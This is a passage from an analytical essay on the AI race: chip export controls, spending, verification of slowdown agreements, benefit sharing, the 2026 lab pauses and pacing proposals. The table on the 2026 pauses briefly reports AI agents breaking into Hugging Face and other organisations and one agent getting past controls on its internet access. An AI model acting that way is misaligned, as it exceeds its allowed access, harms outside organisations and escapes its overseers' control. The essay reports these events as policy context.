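#### Other reasons to spend

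Fear is only one of several explanations for the jump in spending:

- Customers want the product. Large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, repeatedly told investors that they had more orders than they could serve. Companies in that position would build more even without rivals.
- Inputs cost more. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of a data centre and its price doubled, the same data centre would cost 20 per cent more. That alone would turn $410 billion into $492 billion without adding a single machine.
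- The tax system rewards it. A law passed in July 2025 again let American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it.
- Investors expect growth, and executives enjoy running large companies.

Executives have talked about falling behind. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence would be worse. In the simple game discussed earlier, this is the loss a party suffers when it holds back while its rival races. Both men were also explaining heavy spending to their shareholders.

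In early 2025 analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, reported that Microsoft had abandoned or delayed plans for data centres that would have used about two gigawatts of power, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the leases. Microsoft's pullback did not calm its rivals, because it left more capacity for them to take. Later that year Microsoft told investors it was short of capacity. Microsoft was not offering to hold back, though, and nobody had asked the others to do the same, so the episode is weak evidence of what an agreement could do.

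In the cloud business, where companies can rent out their machines if their own plans fail, demand probably explains more of the spending than fear does. Fear and ambition matter more for the largest training runs, which are valuable mainly to whoever is ahead. Cheaper AI seems to have increased both kinds of spending.

### Scarcity imposed on a rival

Governments can also create a shortage on purpose. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut it off in response to Japan's expansion into Indochina. Japan's navy had enough in reserve for a year or two. Its leaders could withdraw from their conquests or fight while they still had fuel, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan was already aggressive before the embargo and had been at war in China for years, but the embargo gave it a date after which it would only get weaker. A declining power has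 the same reason to act early.

The American controls on chips are much milder. Chinese companies can still buy many foreign chips and make their own, and no army will stop moving because it lacks an AI model. But the controls also deny a rival something it thinks it needs, and China has responded by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals.

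| | What happened |
|---|---|
| **October 2022** | The United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. |
| **October 2023** | It extended the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the first limits. |
| **December 2024** | It restricted high-bandwidth memory. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. |
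| **April 2025** | China required licences to export seven rare earths, after new American tariffs. The United States blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. |
| **July and August 2025** | The United States allowed the H20 again in return for a share of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. |
| **September and October 2025** | The United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China announced controls on foreign products containing its rare earths. Trump and Xi then met, and each side suspended its latest measure for a year. |
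| **December 2025 and January 2026** | The United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and take a 25 per cent cut. |

The American and Chinese governments each described their own measures as protecting national security, and each treated the other's as an attempt to hold its country back. Some of these measures are harder than others for a rival to honestly see as defensive. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that in some technologies the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That expresses a wish to stay ahead as well as to be safe, and a Chinese official could reasonably take it as a plan to keep China behind.

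#### The case for restricting

The best evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the team that built Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less, partly because of a shortage of computing power. They might have exaggerated their difficulties to get the rules relaxed, but they also had a commercial reason to sound confident.

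China's own chips have not filled the gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official who favours the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and only 2 per cent in 2027. Shortages strengthen the case for the controls, because when memory is scarce, a chip sold to China is one that an American developer can't have. The January 2026 rule took account of this by limiting sales of each chip to China to half the number sold to American customers, and by requiring exporters to show that American customers would not have to wait for theirs.

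Smugglers have evaded the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The controls have also pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its cheap model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the first set of rules, though any company has reasons to save computing power.

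#### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that under a ban on chip sales to China, Huawei gains the Chinese market and the revenue to fund its research, while Chinese programmers learn to work without American technology. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia would profit from sales to China, so Huang is not neutral, but his concern has a precedent. After China restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan paid to develop a mine in Australia and learned to use less of the metals. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

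China's drive for self-reliance predates the controls. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan set targets for making more of its technology at home. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and more popular with Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than either of the first two.

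Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it takes Huang's argument seriously. Chinese customs officers at first refused to let the chips in. Later in January 2026, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of about 400,000 by a few of its largest technology companies. At the end of February, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from these sales and did not know whether China would allow the imports. A government that thought American chips would make its own industry dependent would behave this way. But this behaviour also weakens the case for selling, because China will not become dependent if it buys only what it needs until its own chips are ready.

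Both sides argue mostly about who will be ahead, and neither has shown that its policy would make China less inclined to race. A larger American lead might allow the United States to slow down safely, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it can also lead the side that is behind to gamble on catching up. Selling chips might reassure China that nobody intends to keep it down, but it would also give a greedy rival more computing power to race with.

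Selling chips to China could reassure it only if it expected the sales to continue. In 2025 alone, the United States blocked the H20 chip, allowed it again and then offered a better one. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country 100 if it had no supply of its own, and building its own industry would cost 15. Building is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above 15 per cent, and a buyer that had seen the rules change this often could easily think it was higher. The United States faces the same choice over rare earths. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

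## Whether AI developers can reassure one another

An AI developer that doubts its rivals' promises to slow down will keep racing, just as a country that doubts it can keep buying chips will build its own. Such promises are easier to trust if each developer can see whether the others are keeping them, would notice a violation in time to respond, would lose little in the meantime, and would still share in the gains if a rival came first. Meeting one of these conditions well can make up for meeting another poorly.

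### What noticing a violation is worth

In the simple game discussed earlier, a side should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose each side has a chance d of noticing that the other has started to race early enough to race too. If it notices in time, both get 2; if it doesn't, the side that raced gets 3 and the careful side gets nothing. The confidence needed to hold back then falls from two-thirds to 2(1 − d)/(3 − d). If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 2(1 − d)/(1 + d), and holding back can make sense once d is above a third.

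| Chance of noticing in time | Hold back if at least this sure of the rival (racing alone worth 3) | The same, if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 67% | Never |
| **50%** | 40% | 67% |
| **90%** | 10% | 11% |

Monitoring that works only half the time would still help a good deal. It protects the careful developer and removes much of what a rival could gain by cheating, so it is useful even when that rival is greedy.

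The warning has to come early, though. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, and a country has hidden 10,000. The run would take it 30 months, so yearly inspections would have a good chance of finding it. But developers keep learning to train with less compute. If the amount needed falls to a third every year, roughly as Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, then two years later the same hidden chips could finish the run in little more than three months. The parties would have to keep lowering a cap on chips to get the same amount of warning.

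Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose one party in 20 cheats, and monitors catch 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest parties. About half of their accusations would then be false, and a government that responded to every accusation by racing would end agreements that nobody had broken.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A trained model is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its missiles, but nobody could be sure that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. It is therefore easier to check that developers aren't training new models than that they have deleted old ones.

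Large-scale training is partly visible. A hundred thousand AI chips need roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. But the photographs can't show what the chips are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Some training now looks much like ordinary use, because the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well.

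In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout a country's economy and military. Inspectors then have to see a great deal to check compliance, and they learn other secrets in the process. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Vaynman and Andrew Coe explained that governments often refuse inspections because whatever reveals cheating can also reveal weaknesses. American officials narrowed the INF Treaty's inspections for this reason. An AI developer has even more to protect, because an inspector who left with its model or training methods would have taken most of its lead.

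### What inspectors could check

Most proposals start with chips, because AI needs large numbers of them and only a few companies make advanced ones. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that each chip should occasionally record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model in its memory. Developers would keep full records of their training runs. An inspector would pick a fingerprint, ask the developer which run it came from, and repeat a small piece of that run on trusted machines to see whether the results matched.

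The inspector would need to check only a small sample of chips. If 1 per cent of a country's chips had been used in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. But the inspector can sample only known chips, so the scheme also needs records that track each chip from the factory.

A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify AI agreements using six largely independent methods. These include security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still detect a violation. The report warned that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

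| What to check | How | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Sales records and signals that show a chip's location | The United States licenses exports, though smugglers get round the rules. Nvidia built optional location software in 2025. |
| **Large data centres** | Satellite pictures, power use, visits | Epoch AI maps them from pictures and building permits. No treaty provides for visits. |
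| **Training runs** | Fingerprints, records, monitoring devices | Researchers have tested parts of the method. European law makes developers report the largest models but relies mainly on what they declare. |
| **Finished models** | Outside tests before release | British and American government institutes have tested new models since 2024, with the developers' consent. |
| **Work inside a developer** | Resident evaluators, whistleblowers | Anthropic and OpenAI promised resident evaluators in September 2026. |

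In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested some of each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. This showed that competitors could cooperate on safety without handing over their methods, but it gave neither company a view of what the other was training.

Equipment that one side controls can increase suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip had hidden features that could track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. China would have little reason to trust a tracker that Washington had designed, and might see it as a weapon. Both countries would probably need to design the tracker together and be free to take it apart.

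### What the careful side would lose

In his November essay, Amodei estimated that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that Chinese models usually trail them by six to 12 months at most. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile summary that quotes him at length. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

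A developer can reduce this loss by using the time well. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from improving its models to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security weaknesses. By its own account, the delay left the company harder to attack and steal from. If it also keeps its chips and staff ready, it can restart quickly when a rival cheats.

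While China is short of chips, the United States could probably overtake it if it broke an agreement, so trusting China is less risky for the United States. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a large lead in compute and mainly need to avoid throwing it away. In September Amodei proposed working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would be unlikely to catch up if the United States cheated. This is the security dilemma again, because the chip controls that make Washington more willing to hold back make Beijing less willing. An agreement that left both sides able to catch up would suit China better, but the United States would have to accept a smaller lead.

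### Sharing the gains

Benefit sharing is a commitment to give others part of the gains from advanced AI, whoever builds it first. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a version for companies in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would promise, before anyone knew who would succeed, to give away a rising share of any profits that were large compared with the world economy. In their example, it would give away 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything above that.

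World output is about $115 trillion, so a company earning 2 per cent of it would make $2.3 trillion, give away about $240 billion and keep about 90 per cent. In Tullock's contest model, its spending on the race would fall by only about a tenth. The donated money would also go to humanity in general, so a losing rival would receive little of it.

A developer can easily promise to share a windfall that is far away, but it can also change the promise before the windfall arrives, as OpenAI did. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit. In October 2025, before it had made a profit, it replaced the limit with ordinary shares. The nonprofit got a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold. The nonprofit may well do better under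 this arrangement unless profits become as vast as the original promise imagined, which was the case the limit was meant for.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI decides which projects are careful enough, and it has continued to compete.

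Owning part of a rival is harder to back out of than a promise. Court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic. If the winner took a prize worth 100, Google's stake would give it 14 if Anthropic won, so Google would still gain 86 more by winning itself. A stake that small would not reassure anyone much, and a larger one would worry the antitrust authorities.

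#### Sharing between countries

Governments could share money, access to AI systems, or the chips and skills to build them. The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, and in return can get help with nuclear power. A similar bargain for AI would give chips or access to AI systems to countries that let inspectors check how they used them.

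Sharing the means of production can also help a country that wants to compete. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Giving access to a finished AI system is safer than giving chips, but the giver can cut off that access, so it is worth less to a country that fears losing it.

A joint project would go further, since the partners would build the most powerful systems together and nobody would come second. In 2025 Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill suggested Intelsat, a satellite consortium led by the United States from 1964, as a model. Its partners owned shares and received service, although an American company at first held more than half of the votes. Intelsat worked well for allies, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competitor, Intersputnik. The United States, Russia and China are all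 members of ITER, which is building a fusion reactor in France, but the project has taken decades and its members were not racing each other to build a reactor. An AI project would also have to stop its members from running secret projects at home, so it would need inspectors as much as any treaty would.

The commitment problem affects all of these schemes, because a country that had won the race would no longer need its partners and could break its promises to them. Partners can reduce the problem by handing over shares or defences early, or by placing chips on each other's territory in advance. Rendall and colleagues also note that advanced AI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but it could do so only once it existed, which is late for an agreement about who builds it.

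### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without an agreement.

| | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Some training for new products, for two weeks. Its largest planned run waited until 28 August. | In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. |
| **Anthropic, August** | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly set up tests. |
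| **OpenAI, September** | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, until it had better safeguards | On 20 September an agent in training got past controls on its internet access. |
| **Anthropic, November** | The start of training for its next flagship model, for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei |

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no developer would hold back while its rivals kept going, so these pauses are evidence that developers sometimes prefer to slow down, at least briefly. But the first three followed incidents, and the developers may have been fixing a fault rather than reassuring rivals, much as a carmaker stops a production line to repair faulty brakes. Both companies also had reason to pause because they risked lawsuits and new laws if their systems attacked someone else.

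Anthropic's November delay is better evidence because no incident prompted it, and because Amodei said the company would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. Its rivals' releases did not suggest that they were waiting. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's rivals had also kept releasing models when it paused. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a new Anthropic model on 28 September, days after OpenAI's second pause, and another on 7 October. Releases are an imperfect guide, since companies finish training a model well before they sell it, and outsiders can't see what a rival is training now. This also limits what a pause can achieve, because it reassures only people who can check that it is happening.

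Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. None of the pauses of 2026 came close to meeting these conditions.

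### The letter and the pledges

In July senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the American government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026). Their statement describes an assurance game, or a prisoner's dilemma they want the government to change. The signatories gave up nothing by signing, and most of them did not run the companies. Still, the statement showed each company's staff that people at the others were worried too, which matters when private doubts keep a race going.

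On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

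He called the evaluators the key to checking any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed the proposal. Altman's answer is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's promise, though a developer gives up much less by letting in evaluators than by falling behind.

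Mowshowitz wrote in December that both companies were letting evaluators in, but without the employee-like access they had promised, because they had intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman described this difficulty. Evaluators also need to be independent enough for a competitor to believe them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It also complains that METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Argentina and Brazil avoided this problem by inspecting each other, but AI companies would be reluctant to let a competitor's staff inspect them.

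#### The accord and the November proposals

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary from AI Central, summarises the 308-word text as saying that each company should monitor its models' abilities, give an internal team power to verify its controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and it does not limit the speed of development. The companies already did most of this, so signing could not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. The accord's main value is that it applies the same short list of measures to six rivals and mentions turning them into law.

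Congress had passed no such law by the end of November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes how the leading developers asked for limits again on 30 November. Amodei wanted a law that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed a shared limit on how far AI could surpass humans, which developers could raise only by proving their safeguards.

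A waiting period slows development most when AI does most of the research. A developer that needs six months for each generation of models makes two a year, and a 90-day wait before each would cut that to about one and a third. If automation shortened the work to one month, the developer could make 12 generations a year without a wait but only three with one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, exempting safety research. If each generation took one month of work, that wait would allow about eight a year.

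The two proposals would affect leading developers differently. A waiting period would slow everyone and leave their order much the same. A limit on ability would stop the leader while the others caught up, so a leading company that supports one is offering to give up more of its lead. Amodei's proposal would have some of the same effect, since regulators could hold back a more capable model that lacked matching safeguards.

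Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone who matters joined it. Amodei has not settled that question, and Nicholson left the same case out of his railway memorandum.

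### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics replied that the companies asking for a slowdown would benefit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford audits that small ones can't. According to Fortune (2026), he had objected in August that China would not accept the same constraints.

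Critics can point to Amodei's own statement in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. Such an offer suits whoever is ahead, as Britain's naval proposals did in 1912. But Anthropic has also given up some of its lead by delaying its next model, which a company interested only in staying ahead would not do. It could be motivated by both safety and a wish to stay ahead. Rules that exempted small developers or were stricter for the leaders would answer part of the critics' objection.

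The government might not be a trustworthy referee. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Democrats and Republicans might each worry about the other having that power, and foreign governments would worry about either party having it.

#### The antitrust question

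American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, but say that rivals may not agree to do so.

If the plaintiffs are right, antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, which is riskiest for it, but forbids the agreement with rivals that would make slowing down safe. Public promises help rivals trust each other, but they would also become evidence of an illegal agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

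Current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already allows real cooperation on safety. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

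The officials are probably right about sharing test methods or warnings of attacks. A 2014 government policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. The statement does not cover agreements about how fast to develop products or when to release them, which pacing would require. A law that set the same speed limit for every company would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

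### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

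The exchange due by November seems to have consisted mainly of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, which lasted an hour and also covered trade and oil. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In November 2024, Xi and Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither promise slows AI development, and neither government could easily check whether the other's officers were making decisions or merely approving a machine's.

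BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on AI guardrails but did not say what they would be. On the same day, Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, records Beijing's objections. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) quotes analysts who saw few concrete results from the year's three summits.

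The incident channel may prove the most useful result. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. A prompt and believable explanation could stop them from retaliating. Schelling's frightened governments, each responding to the other's false alarms, needed explanations of this kind too. Neither side has to give up anything in the race to use the channel, which is probably why both accepted it.

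George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that starting with something easy can build trust in trade talks. Argentina and Brazil also started with easy steps, but their presidents went on to visit each other's secret nuclear plants. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.
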